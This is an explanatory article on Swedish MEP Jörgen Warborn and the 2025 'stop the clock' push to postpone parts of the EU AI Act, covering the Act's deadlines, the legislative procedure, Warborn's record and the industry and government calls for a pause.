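# Jörgen Warborn and the 2025 push to "stop the clock" on the EU AI Act

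## The AI Act's deadlines and how they can be postponed

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages over the following three years. In 2025, some companies and politicians asked the EU to postpone the remaining stages, which is known in Brussels as "stopping the clock". Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish member of the European Parliament from the centre-right European People's Party, belongs to the political camp that wanted to loosen the rules and delay them. The effect of a postponement depends on which date moves, because very different duties take effect on each one.

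The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, then amended and passed it. The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they can do. It bans a few uses and puts strict conditions on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Most other systems face light duties or none. According to *AI Act implementation timeline*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025), Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models during the negotiations. These models, like the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

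### The timetable in mid-2025

The original dates, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, were these:

| Date | What starts to apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; a duty to train staff in AI | Social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of GPAI models | The model underneath a chatbot |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III | A tool that ranks job applicants |
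| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates | AI in a surgical robot |

The bans were already in effect when the argument about delay took off, so the argument was about the other three rows. (In 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the two high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028.)

### What the duties require

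The European Commission's online edition of *Article 53* lists the obligations of a company that, for example, trains the model behind a chatbot and releases it in the EU in September 2025. The company must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request. It must give separate documentation to any firm that builds on the model. A bank that wants a customer-service assistant, for instance, has to know what the model does badly before it can meet its own obligations. The company also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. Finally, it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

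Under the European Commission's guidelines, explained in its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. At 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its failures or misuse could do damage across the whole EU market. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider that gives its model away under a genuine open-source licence is exempt from most of the paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk. These obligations mostly don't apply to firms that adapt someone else's model, which become providers themselves only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

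The high-risk duties look more like product safety law. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives software sold to sort CVs and rank applicants as an example of high risk. The worry is that nobody may be able to find out why the software marked an applicant down, and so nobody could tell whether it was unfair.

The firm must continuously find and manage risks, and use training and test data that are relevant and representative. The tool must log its operation automatically, and the logs must be kept for at least six months, according to a checklist from the law firm Taylor Wessing. *Article 16*, in a copy of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires a quality management system and a "conformity assessment", a formal check against the requirements before the first sale. The firm then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product.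 Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems ever need an outside assessor. The maker of a hiring tool therefore does the check itself, which saves money but leaves the firm to judge alone whether it has done enough.

### When a duty applies and when a fine can follow

The Act set the duties on GPAI providers to start a year before the Commission could fine them for a breach. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* gives the original wording of the clause that contains all the Act's dates. Under that clause, the GPAI chapter and the penalties chapter apply from 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which lets the Commission fine GPAI providers. Article 101 was to apply from the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026.

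From that day, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can demand information, demand access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. During the year before, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, relied on "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies.

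Providers that had put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 had until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. With this extra time for older models and no fines for the first year, the GPAI deadline that caused such alarm in the summer of 2025 was less strict than it sounded. Providers of new models still had a legal duty to comply during that first year, though, and a company that has not kept records of its training data will struggle to reconstruct them a year later.

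The maker of the hiring tool had no comparable year of practice. Its duties and the powers to enforce them were both due on 2 August 2026, and the fines for breaching them, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, a law firm's edition of the penalties chapter, go up to the same €15 million or 3%. (For the banned practices the maximum is €35 million or 7%.)

High-risk systems have their own grace rule. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the cut-off date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The European Union spelled this out in the 2026 amending law. If the cut-off moves with the start date, a hiring tool that reaches private employers during the extra months can stay on the market in its existing design and may never have to meet the high-risk requirements.

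### What the standards and the code are for

The Act states its requirements in general terms. It requires the CV-sorting firm to use representative data, which could mean data that represents the people who apply for that kind of job, the national workforce or the whole population of the EU. A tool might pass a test based on one of these groups and fail a test based on another.

Harmonised standards are supposed to settle such questions. They are technical specifications that the Commission ordered in May 2023 from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. This is called a "presumption of conformity". Marcelin and Killmayer cite the Commission's own research centre, which called it crucial to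 have the standards before the high-risk duties begin, but in mid-2025 the standards were running late.

The Act does not make standards compulsory, so the claim that nobody can comply without one is overstated. But a firm without a standard has to devise and document its own method, which a regulator may later reject. It may also have to redo the work if the standard, once published, requires something different. A large company with a compliance department can carry that risk more easily than a start-up can.

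For GPAI models, the corresponding document is the code of practice, a voluntary text with specific measures for meeting the duties. Providers may rely on it until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that neither signs the code nor follows a standard must show what the Act calls "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. The code is legally weaker than a standard because following it gives no presumption of conformity. It still had considerable practical value in the first year, because the AI Office promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment at once.

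The code was due in early May 2025, three months before the duties began to apply, but companies were still waiting for it at the start of July. They had little other guidance. Anna-Lena Kempf, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, pointed out in the firm's *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) that no court decisions or administrative orders yet showed how the provisions would work in practice. The Commission's guidelines give its own interpretation of the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

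### How to stop the clock

The original Article 113 sets the AI Act's deadlines as calendar dates, which do not depend on whether the standards or the code are ready. If either is late, the deadlines still apply unless a new law changes them.

The Commission cannot do this alone. Parliament endorsed the AI Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council did so on 21 May, as European Sources Online records, and an act of both institutions needs both of them to change it. The Commission does have some discretion over how hard it enforces the rules, and the AI Office's promise of good faith is an example. That leaves the duty itself in force. A postponement has to go through these steps:

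1. The Commission proposes a short amending law that replaces the old dates with new ones. Parliament and the Council can urge it to do so, but they cannot table the proposal themselves.
2. Parliament and the Council each take a position. If both accept the same text, it needs only formal approval. If either wants changes, negotiators have to agree on a compromise, and both institutions vote on that.
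3. The EU publishes the law in the Official Journal, and it enters into force on the day that the law itself specifies.

All of this has to happen before the old date. Otherwise the duty starts to apply, and companies that were counting on the delay are in breach. The EU has more than once postponed a duty shortly before it was due to apply. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* of its simplification laws shows that ministers postponed supply-chain checks for battery makers on 18 July 2025, one month before those checks were due to begin.

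### The precedent from spring 2025

The model for postponing the AI Act was a directive on corporate sustainability. Two earlier EU laws required large companies to report on their social and environmental record, and to look for and deal with harm to people and the environment ("due diligence"). On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of both laws. It also proposed cutting back the rules themselves, but put that second proposal on a slower track. The delay was meant to spare companies the cost of preparing for requirements that might soon change.

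The Council endorsed the delay unchanged on 26 March, so Parliament could complete its adoption by accepting the same text. On 1 April Parliament voted by 427 to 221, with 14 abstentions, to use its urgent procedure, according to the European Parliament's *Sustainability and due diligence* (2025), a press release from that day. Two days later it passed the delay itself by 531 to 69, with 17 abstentions, a result also given in its file on the bill, *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*. Quite a few members evidently objected more to the haste than to the delay.

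The Council gave its final approval on 14 April. *Directive (EU) 2025/794* appeared in the Official Journal on 16 April, forty-nine days after the proposal, and entered into force the next day. National parliaments normally get eight weeks to examine a draft, which would have delayed the Council's adoption until at least late April, so lawmakers invoked an exception for urgent cases.

The directive gave two more years to large companies that had not yet started reporting and to listed small and medium-sized companies. It gave no extra time to the first group required to report, which was already due to do so in 2025. It also delayed the due-diligence rules for the biggest companies by one year, to July 2028.

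In February 2026 the Council approved the slower proposal, which requires only companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover to report, according to the Council of the EU. The old threshold for large companies had been 250 employees. Many firms that had received a two-year delay therefore no longer had to report at all. A stop-the-clock law formally changes only dates, but it can give legislators time to narrow the rules before companies have to comply.

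The directive was a template for changing the AI Act's deadlines, but it required member states to amend their national laws by 31 December 2025. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so an amending regulation could move its dates without waiting for national parliaments to legislate.

Time was the bigger obstacle, at least for the GPAI duties. Lawyers at Covington, on the firm's blog Inside Global Tech (2025), calculated that Parliament's last session before the summer break fell in the week of 7 July 2025, and that any deal with the Council would have to be ready before 10 July. They thought this "not impossible" with enough political will. The sustainability directive had taken 36 days from the Commission's proposal to the vote in Parliament. At that speed, a proposal to postpone the GPAI duties would have been needed by about 4 June. The high-risk duties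 were more than a year away, leaving time for an ordinary negotiation.

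## Jörgen Warborn's views on AI regulation and delay

Warborn came to AI policy from business. He started his first company at 17 and later ran several small IT and marketing firms, according to his official EPP Group profile, *Jörgen WARBORN*. He was mayor of Varberg, a town on Sweden's west coast, before he entered the Swedish parliament for the centre-right Moderate Party in 2014. He has been a member of the European Parliament since 2019, where he works mainly on trade and coordinates the EPP's members on the International Trade Committee.

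Warborn became president of SME Europe, an EPP-affiliated organisation that lobbies for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), in September 2024 and still held the post in December 2025. In 2025 he was also Parliament's rapporteur, the member who drafts its position and leads its negotiations, for the first "omnibus", the package on corporate sustainability rules that included the stop-the-clock directive. He did not lead Parliament's work on the AI Act or on the 2026 law that amended it.

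### His case against a heavy AI law

Warborn explained his views on the AI Act most fully in an interview with Svenskt Näringsliv, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise. The interview is undated but probably from 2022. It describes the bill as under debate in both the Council and Parliament, but Brånby (2022) still expected Parliament's debate to start soon in *AI Act begins to take shape*, an article published on the confederation's website on 26 January. Warborn was therefore talking about the Commission's draft, about three years before the push to stop the clock. He didn't discuss general-purpose models.

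His hosts introduced the interview by calling the draft far too comprehensive and full of vague legal concepts. Svenskt Näringsliv asked in its January 2026 position paper, *Digital Omnibus för AI*, for the high-risk rules to start no earlier than 2 August 2028.

Warborn called himself a "huge technology optimist" who expects AI to become as natural a part of society as electricity. He gave the examples of trucks that avoid collisions and systems that warn doctors about a patient's risk factors. He thought the public debate focused too much on the dangers. He argued that if the rules made AI too expensive to develop in the EU, other countries would develop the products Europeans use, and Europe would lose prosperity and control.

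That is a reasonable worry about investment, but a company that moves abroad still has to comply with the AI Act if it sells a high-risk system in the EU. A hiring tool from California has to meet the same requirements as one from Stockholm. The argument is stronger when it is about size, because a Swedish start-up can't spread the cost of compliance over a worldwide business as a large American company can.

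Warborn also doubted that the EU needed a law specifically about AI. He said that intentional harm, discrimination and privacy violations were already illegal, so a new law risked regulating the same things twice.

If the CV-sorting tool marks down applicants with gaps in their careers, and so rejects more women than men, EU law treats this as indirect discrimination, even if nobody intended it, unless the employer can justify it. So Warborn was right that the law already covers the outcome.

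A rejected applicant will struggle to find out whether she was discriminated against, because she sees only her own rejection. Under EU equality law, the employer has to disprove discrimination once she has shown facts that suggest it, but she has to obtain those facts first. In the *Meister* case in 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, although a court may count a refusal to disclose any information against the employer. And if the recruiter doesn't know why the software ranked her low, even an honest answer won't help her much.

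The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to meet its duties before the first sale, whether or not anyone has complained, while discrimination law requires no such work in advance. The EU could perhaps have amended its discrimination law to require audits of hiring software, which would have met Warborn's objection to a technology-specific act, but he did not suggest this in the interview.

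### Where he wanted to draw the line

Warborn said that if there had to be an AI law, it should focus "with precision on high-risk AI" and leave the rest alone. The Commission's draft already sorted systems by risk, so the disagreement was about which uses to classify as high-risk and how strictly to regulate them.

His amendments are more specific. Parltrack, a database of parliamentary records, lists 95 of them in *Activities of Jörgen WARBORN related to 2021/0106(COD)*. He also followed the bill for his group as "shadow" rapporteur on one committee's opinion. This was apparently the Transport Committee, where he was a substitute member, which would explain why several of the amendments are about cars.

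One amendment would have added a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) calling for a "permissive legislative framework" that does not divert money from research into unnecessary compliance. Parltrack's *63 Amendments of Tomas TOBÉ related to 2021/0106(COD)* dates it to 13 June 2022 and shows that Tobé, another Moderate, signed it too. Others would have changed the rules themselves:

- The Commission wanted the data behind high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Warborn's version kept only "relevant" and "representative". The final Act asks for error-free and complete data "to the best extent possible", which is somewhere in between.
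- AI systems designed and used specifically for research and development would have been outside the law.
- Before adding AI requirements to the rules for cars, the Commission would have had to look for actual gaps in existing car legislation.
- The list of high-risk uses would have included live biometric identification by police in public places, such as facial recognition. The Commission had proposed to ban this, with exceptions, and Warborn also tabled amendments to the ban.

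Warborn's argument for relying on existing law is most convincing in the car amendment. Regulators already approve cars before they go on sale, so a second set of checks might duplicate the first. The argument is weaker for hiring tools, because nobody approves them before they go on sale.

The Commission's draft let it write its own technical specifications where harmonised standards did not exist or were insufficient. In another amendment, Warborn wanted the recital on this power to limit it to "exceptional cases" in which industry and technical experts thought the normal standards process could not deal with a pressing concern about safety or rights. He presumably wanted engineers to settle the details instead of officials. But the standards were late in 2025, and their absence became the main argument for a pause. If the Commission had had less freedom to fill the gap, companies would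 have depended even more on the standards bodies.

### Small firms and uniform rules

Warborn said that most small businesses, unlike large companies, cannot hire consultants or employ their own experts. His point is hard to dispute, since writing the technical documentation for a hiring tool costs about the same whether the tool has ten customers or ten thousand.

This argument seems to support templates, free advice and cheap standards more than exemptions, because an applicant whom software unfairly rejects is no better off if a small firm made it. It also only partly supports a delay, since Google would get the same extra months as a start-up. Small firms would gain most from a delay if the standards were ready before it ended.

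He also wanted every member state to interpret the rules the same way, and wanted authorities to help companies get things right instead of "appearing with a stick and a load of fines after the fact".

This is hard to reconcile with relying on existing law. EU discrimination law consists of directives, which each country writes into its own legislation, and it mostly works after the fact, when somebody sues. A single regulation with agreed standards is closer to what Warborn was asking for. He seems to have partly accepted this, because he said in the same interview that an EU-wide approach to AI would be good as long as it was "unbureaucratic". Even a regulation doesn't guarantee uniformity, though, since national authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules.

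### The seminar of September 2025

On 23 September 2025, Warborn and SME Europe hosted a breakfast seminar in Parliament about simplifying technology rules. SME Europe's summary of the event, *From Red Tape to Growth* (2025), paraphrases each speaker.

Warborn talked about Sweden, where early incentives had put computers within most people's reach and helped produce a generation of entrepreneurs. He said Europe needed to make similar choices about AI, and that regulation should target real problems and not impose restrictions pre-emptively. He also wanted more capital for growing companies, more talent from abroad and a trade policy that opened new markets.

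In the 1990s the Swedish government gave companies tax incentives to provide their employees with PCs and invested millions in high-speed internet (Euronews, 2026). Those policies are a precedent for public investment in AI, but they are little help in deciding whether a hiring tool should undergo checks before it goes on sale.

Warborn came closest to discussing the AI Act in his remark about pre-emptive restrictions. Taken literally, the remark would rule out the Act's whole high-risk chapter, which requires a conformity assessment before a system is first sold. But he had accepted a law focused on high-risk uses in the earlier interview, so he may have meant something narrower.

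Other people made the more striking claims at the seminar. Martin Thelle of Implement Consulting said that generative AI could add up to €1.4 trillion to the EU's GDP, and that complex regulation could cut the productivity gains from AI by over 30%. Maria Ramstedt of Ericsson warned that the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, on top of sector-specific rules, could create uncertainty for companies. But Mignon Lebon, from the Dutch representation to the EU, said regulation could give companies legal certainty and predictability. SME Europe does not report any comment by Warborn on the Act's deadlines.

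### What he said and how he voted on delay

Warborn is not known to have asked the EU in 2025 to postpone either the GPAI duties or the high-risk duties, though he may well have done so in a speech or on social media. His general views are consistent with a delay, but they don't show which duties he would have postponed, or for how long.

The quotation most easily misattributed to Warborn is from Arba Kokalari, another Swedish Moderate in the EPP. In June 2025, when Sweden's prime minister was calling for a postponement, she said that if the standards were not ready, "we should stop the clock for certain parts of the AI Act". Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* quotes her, citing Politico. In January 2026, European Newsroom reported her appointment as rapporteur on the AI simplification file, which she led with the Irish liberal Michael McNamara. She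 was still asking for "stop-the-clock" rules in *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, a European Parliament press release about the committee vote that March. The two MEPs are also easy to confuse because Warborn was working on a different "omnibus", with its own "stop-the-clock" law, for much of the same period.

Warborn's votes are a better guide to his position, though they date from 2026. On 26 March, Parliament adopted its negotiating position on postponing the high-risk rules by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Kokalari and Tobé voted for it. Warborn's name is missing from all three lists in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026), and from the corrections members filed afterwards, so he didn't vote. This was probably not a protest, because he also missed the next two votes, on a convention about ship sales and a scientific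 agreement with Lebanon.

On 16 June, Parliament approved the final compromise by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. This time Warborn voted in favour. His vote follows from the totals by country and political group in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, which show that all 21 Swedish members voted, none of them abstained, and no EPP member voted against.

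He therefore accepted later dates for high-risk systems, at least as part of a package. The same text banned AI tools that make fake nude images of people and removed overlapping safety rules for machinery, so members could have supported it for several reasons. It is also unclear from this vote whether he had wanted to delay the GPAI duties in the summer of 2025.

### His work on the sustainability omnibus

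Warborn's record on sustainability law is much clearer. The Commission wanted to limit sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees. In June 2025 Warborn proposed raising that threshold to 3,000, but the final law kept the Commission's figure.

European Newsroom reported that Warborn also sought far-right support for his proposals because of disagreements over how much to simplify. In October 2025, Parliament rejected a compromise between the EPP and the centre-left and liberal groups by 318 votes to 309. In November, it passed a version with deeper cuts by 382 to 249, with the help of groups to the EPP's right.

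This work led to an ethics complaint, which concerned sustainability law and not the AI Act. On 15 December 2025, Transparency International EU and nine other organisations asked Parliament's advisory committee on members' conduct to investigate whether Warborn's presidency of SME Europe, a registered lobbying organisation, conflicted with his role as rapporteur. According to *Ten civil society organisations submit conflict-of-interest complaint on leading Omnibus MEP* (Jansen, 2025), he had denied any conflict of interest in his official declarations. No public reply to the complaint or decision on it is known.

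The postponement of the AI Act did not need the alliance Warborn had used. In the June 2026 vote, 88% of the Socialists and Democrats who took part supported the compromise, as did 76% of the Greens, according to HowTheyVote.eu. Most of the groups to the EPP's right abstained, including 83% of the European Conservatives and Reformists and every member of Europe of Sovereign Nations who took part.

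## The case for a pause: Kristersson, the company letter and their allies

Governments were discussing a delay about a month before the best-known company letter appeared. At a meeting of telecoms ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025, Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, proposed a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council at the time.

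Poland wanted to pause the Act until the technical standards were available, according to DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application*, a law firm's note from shortly before the meeting. The reported plan would also have widened the exemptions for small and medium-sized firms, waived some requirements for simple AI systems and created a forum to keep the EU's digital regulators consistent with each other.

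The ministers disagreed about a delay. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Czech deputy minister Jan Kavalirek wanted to delay by two years all the provisions that did not yet apply. Spain's digital minister, Oscar López, supported simpler rules but said the task was "synchronizing our clocks", not stopping them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act".

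Virkkunen also complained that the discussion had already made companies less willing to engage with the process. This is a drawback of campaigning for a delay, because a company that expects a pause has little reason to spend money on preparing and will be less ready if the pause never comes.

Her offer was narrower than the headlines suggested. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* that the Commission's internal talks had so far covered only the high-risk rules. The GPAI duties were due in August, and the Commission did not expect to propose an amending law until the last quarter of the year. Standerski suggested that, in the meantime, the Commission could informally agree not to sue member states for failing to implement the rules on time. That might have protected governments that were slow to set up their authorities, but it would have done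 little for a company like OpenAI or Mistral, because the GPAI duties bind companies directly and the Commission enforces them itself.

### Kristersson's call

Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, leads the Moderate Party, to which Warborn belongs. On 23 June he told the Swedish parliament's EU committee what he planned to say at that week's summit of EU leaders. According to the Riksdag's transcript, *Information och samråd inför möte i Europeiska rådet den 26–27 juni 2025* (2025), he gave the AI Act as an example of confusing EU regulation because it was about to take effect without common standards. He saw an obvious risk that Europe would keep falling behind in technology and that companies would not release new products there, which would hold back business and investment.

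He didn't use the word "pause" in that passage. Two days later his office confirmed that he would raise a pause at the summit, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*, which described him as the first head of government to call for one. (The Czech government had asked for a delay earlier that month, but through a deputy minister.)

The Riksdag's *Återrapport från möte i Europeiska rådet den 26–27 juni 2025* (2025) records that after the summit Sweden's EU minister, Jessica Rosencrantz, told the committee that Kristersson had raised the AI rules and the need for common standards. She did not mention a pause either. But in July Kristersson sent Commission President Ursula von der Leyen a list of demands that included a grace period for the AI Act, as MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025)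 reported in September.

Kristersson had already warned in February, at the Techarena conference in Stockholm, that Europe could become "some kind of a museum" if it did not change course, according to a CNBC report that Newsio republished. He pointed out that the American and Chinese economies had grown far faster than Europe's for 20 years. The AI Act can't explain much of that gap, since it only entered into force in 2024, and Kristersson also blamed a lack of capital and talent.

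The argument about standards is better, but it applies to the high-risk rules, which were still more than a year away. The duties due in August 2025 were for general-purpose AI models, and companies were waiting for the code of practice for those. So strictly, Kristersson had given a reason to move the 2026 deadline but not the 2025 one.

The fear that companies would withhold products from the EU was plausible, but the best-known cases had causes that pausing the AI Act would not have addressed. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta held back its AI assistant the same year after Ireland's data protection authority objected to its plans to train on users' posts.

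### The appeals from industry

On 26 June, the day the summit opened, CCIA Europe (2025) asked EU leaders to instruct the Commission to change its "unrealistic timeline". The technology lobby group's members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, according to InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*. The group said that a rushed rollout would put at risk the €3.4 trillion that the Commission expected AI to add to the EU economy by 2030. That figure estimates what AI as a whole might contribute and does not show how much of it depends on a delay. The US Chamber of Commerce had already backed the Polish proposal on the day of the ministers' meeting, in a post by Helzer and Torres (2025).

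Start-up founders and investors wrote a separate letter. Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish health-tech company Kry, told reporters that Kristersson's stand had inspired him to draft it. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reports that close to 30 people signed, including Anton Osika of the Swedish coding company Lovable. They called the planned rollout a "rushed ticking time bomb" and wanted a pause until the law was clear. MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the letter as citing both Kristersson and the delays to the code of practice.

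The EU AI Champions Initiative organised the letter that got the most attention, which came out on 3 July. The initiative is a business coalition led by General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm that had invested in the French AI company Mistral. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. They addressed it to von der Leyen, Virkkunen and two other commissioners, Stéphane Séjourné and Valdis Dombrovskis.

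The executives asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" on both the GPAI and the high-risk duties, to let companies implement the rules reasonably and to allow "further simplification of the new rules". They complained that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU regulation threatened European AI companies and made it harder for other industries to use AI on the scale that global competition required. They accepted that AI needed regulation, as long as it was simple and practical, and did not ask the EU to repeal the Act.

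Press reports disagree about how many people signed:

- SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the Financial Times, gave 44 company chiefs.
- The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, gave 46 executives.
- Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*, gave 49 business leaders, and Pinsent Masons gave 50.

Reported counts of the letter's signatories differ partly because some reporters counted companies and others counted everyone who signed. The list on the initiative's website also seems to have grown. By July 2026 it had 58 names: 52 representatives of companies, five representatives of trade associations and the head of the initiative.

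Alphabet and Meta are not on that list, although TechDefused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* named them among the companies behind the letter. This was most likely a mix-up with CCIA Europe's appeal a week earlier. Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, listed Siemens, but the name on the website is Siemens Energy, a separate company.

Most of the companies that signed the letter don't sell general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, do, but Carrefour runs supermarkets, Ravensburger makes jigsaw puzzles and Südzucker makes sugar. Companies like these mostly buy AI from somebody else, and the GPAI duties require the seller to tell firms that build on a model what it can and can't do. A two-year pause would have let OpenAI and Google, neither of which signed, withhold that information from the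 signatories.

### Which delay did they want?

The proposals all went under the name "stop the clock" but were quite different. Two more groups joined the campaign in October. Almega, a Swedish employers' organisation, gave its position in *Feedback to the European Commission regarding the Digital Omnibus* (2025). The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, made its case through its secretary general, Toffaletti (2025), in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*.

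| Who | What they wanted to postpone | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Czech government | Everything that did not yet apply | Two years |
| Company letter | GPAI and high-risk duties | Two years, with simpler rules to follow |
| Almega | High-risk duties, plus a grace period for the GPAI code | At least two years for the high-risk duties |
| Polish government | Duties whose standards or code were not ready | Until they were ready |
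| Start-up letter | The rollout in general | Until the law was clear |
| DIGITAL SME Alliance | High-risk duties, for small firms only | Until six months after the standards, guidance and test environments were working |

In June, Virkkunen's and Arba Kokalari's positions were closest to Poland's. Kristersson's reasoning supports a similar position, but he did not publicly say how long he wanted to wait. Denmark, which took over the Council presidency from Poland in July, also cited the late standards as the reason for a pause, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

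A fixed delay is easy to plan around, but somebody has to guess the right length. If the standards take three years, companies will ask for another delay. If the standards take one year, people applying for jobs or loans will wait an extra year for protection that companies could already have provided.

Tying the delay to the standards avoids guessing at a date, and it fits the complaint better. But experts from industry help write the standards, so companies would have some control over their own deadline. Standerski admitted that any postponement could lead industry to slow this work down. He also said that some of the people he was dealing with worried that a conditional date would never arrive, while others worried that a fixed delay of, say, six months would leave everyone in the same situation.

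Using the delay to rewrite the rules is a different aim that doesn't depend on the standards. Even if every standard had been ready in July 2025, the executives could still have asked for time to simplify the Act. Business opposition was also older than the missing standards. Two years earlier, more than 150 managers had appealed to legislators to reconsider the planned law, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*.

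The executives were entitled to ask for a change in the law, but they wrote that they had "developed detailed proposals" without including any, so readers couldn't tell which duties they wanted to drop. The omission mattered because many companies had already received a delay under the sustainability directive and then an exemption from it.

### Could companies have complied in time?

The strongest argument for a pause was that the EU was about to enforce rules without telling companies how to follow them, though the strength of this argument depends on the deadline.

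The code of practice for GPAI models was due on 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay to intense debate and lobbying. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties. On 18 July, about two weeks before the duties began, the Commission published its guidelines on which models the rules cover.

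That is very little time to set up a copyright policy or document a model, and a company about to release a new model had good reason to be annoyed. But the Commission could not issue fines in the first year, and drafts of the code had been public since November 2024. A ten-week slip might have justified a few months' grace, which the law in effect already gave, but it doesn't justify a two-year pause. The executives published their letter one week before the code appeared, so their complaint that it was missing was soon out of date.

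The case for delaying the high-risk rules was much better. The Commission had wanted the standards by the end of April 2025, but by Toffaletti's count, CEN and CENELEC had published only 15 of the 45 planned standards by October. A maker of hiring software probably wouldn't need all 45, but the Commission had not yet published any of them itself, so following the 15 gave no presumption of conformity. Even on optimistic projections, nearly half the standards would not be ready by August 2026.

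The standards were delayed partly because the Commission had ordered them a year before the Act was final, so the engineers began working from a text that politicians were still changing. They also had to reach agreement across many countries on how to test for things like bias, which is harder than agreeing on physical dimensions. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short. But Zenner opposed backing down because he thought it would make the EU look ready to give up its plans at the first sign of opposition.

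Small firms also lacked other help promised by the Act, such as priority access to "regulatory sandboxes", where firms can test their systems under a regulator's supervision. In May 2025 only Spain had a sandbox ready, according to Toffaletti, and ten countries had not even proposed the necessary legislation. Only eight countries had clearly named the authorities that would supervise the market. As a result, small firms often had nobody to answer their questions, though they might also have had nobody checking their compliance.

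Like Warborn, Toffaletti argued that small firms would struggle most with the cost. Julia Elf, who runs a new health company with Schildt, told Sifted that the result would be less innovation and more concentration. Concerns about small firms and concentration are a strange reason to give a company as large as Airbus more time.

A delay only for small firms might not have helped them much. A large bank would still have had duties as a user of a start-up's hiring tool, so it might have demanded the paperwork anyway or bought from a bigger supplier.

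It is also unclear how much time companies need once a standard exists. Almega said up to two years, while Toffaletti, whose members have far fewer lawyers, said six months. Neither gave evidence for their figure, and both groups were asking for a delay at the time.

Late standards made it harder to comply, but not impossible. The maker of a hiring tool could already have built in automatic logging, written its technical documentation and set up a process for finding risks. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise wanted the rules to wait for the standards, but it still advised its members to prepare. In its *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025), the Confederation's expert Adam Ack said that companies already mapping their AI systems and strengthening their internal controls would be best prepared when the pause ended.

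Tests for representative data and accuracy were riskier to start early. Makers of biometric systems had a more concrete problem, because they can assess their own products only if they follow a harmonised standard or an official substitute for one. Without either, the law requires them to pay an outside assessor.

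## The Commission's refusal, the case against delay, and the 2026 law

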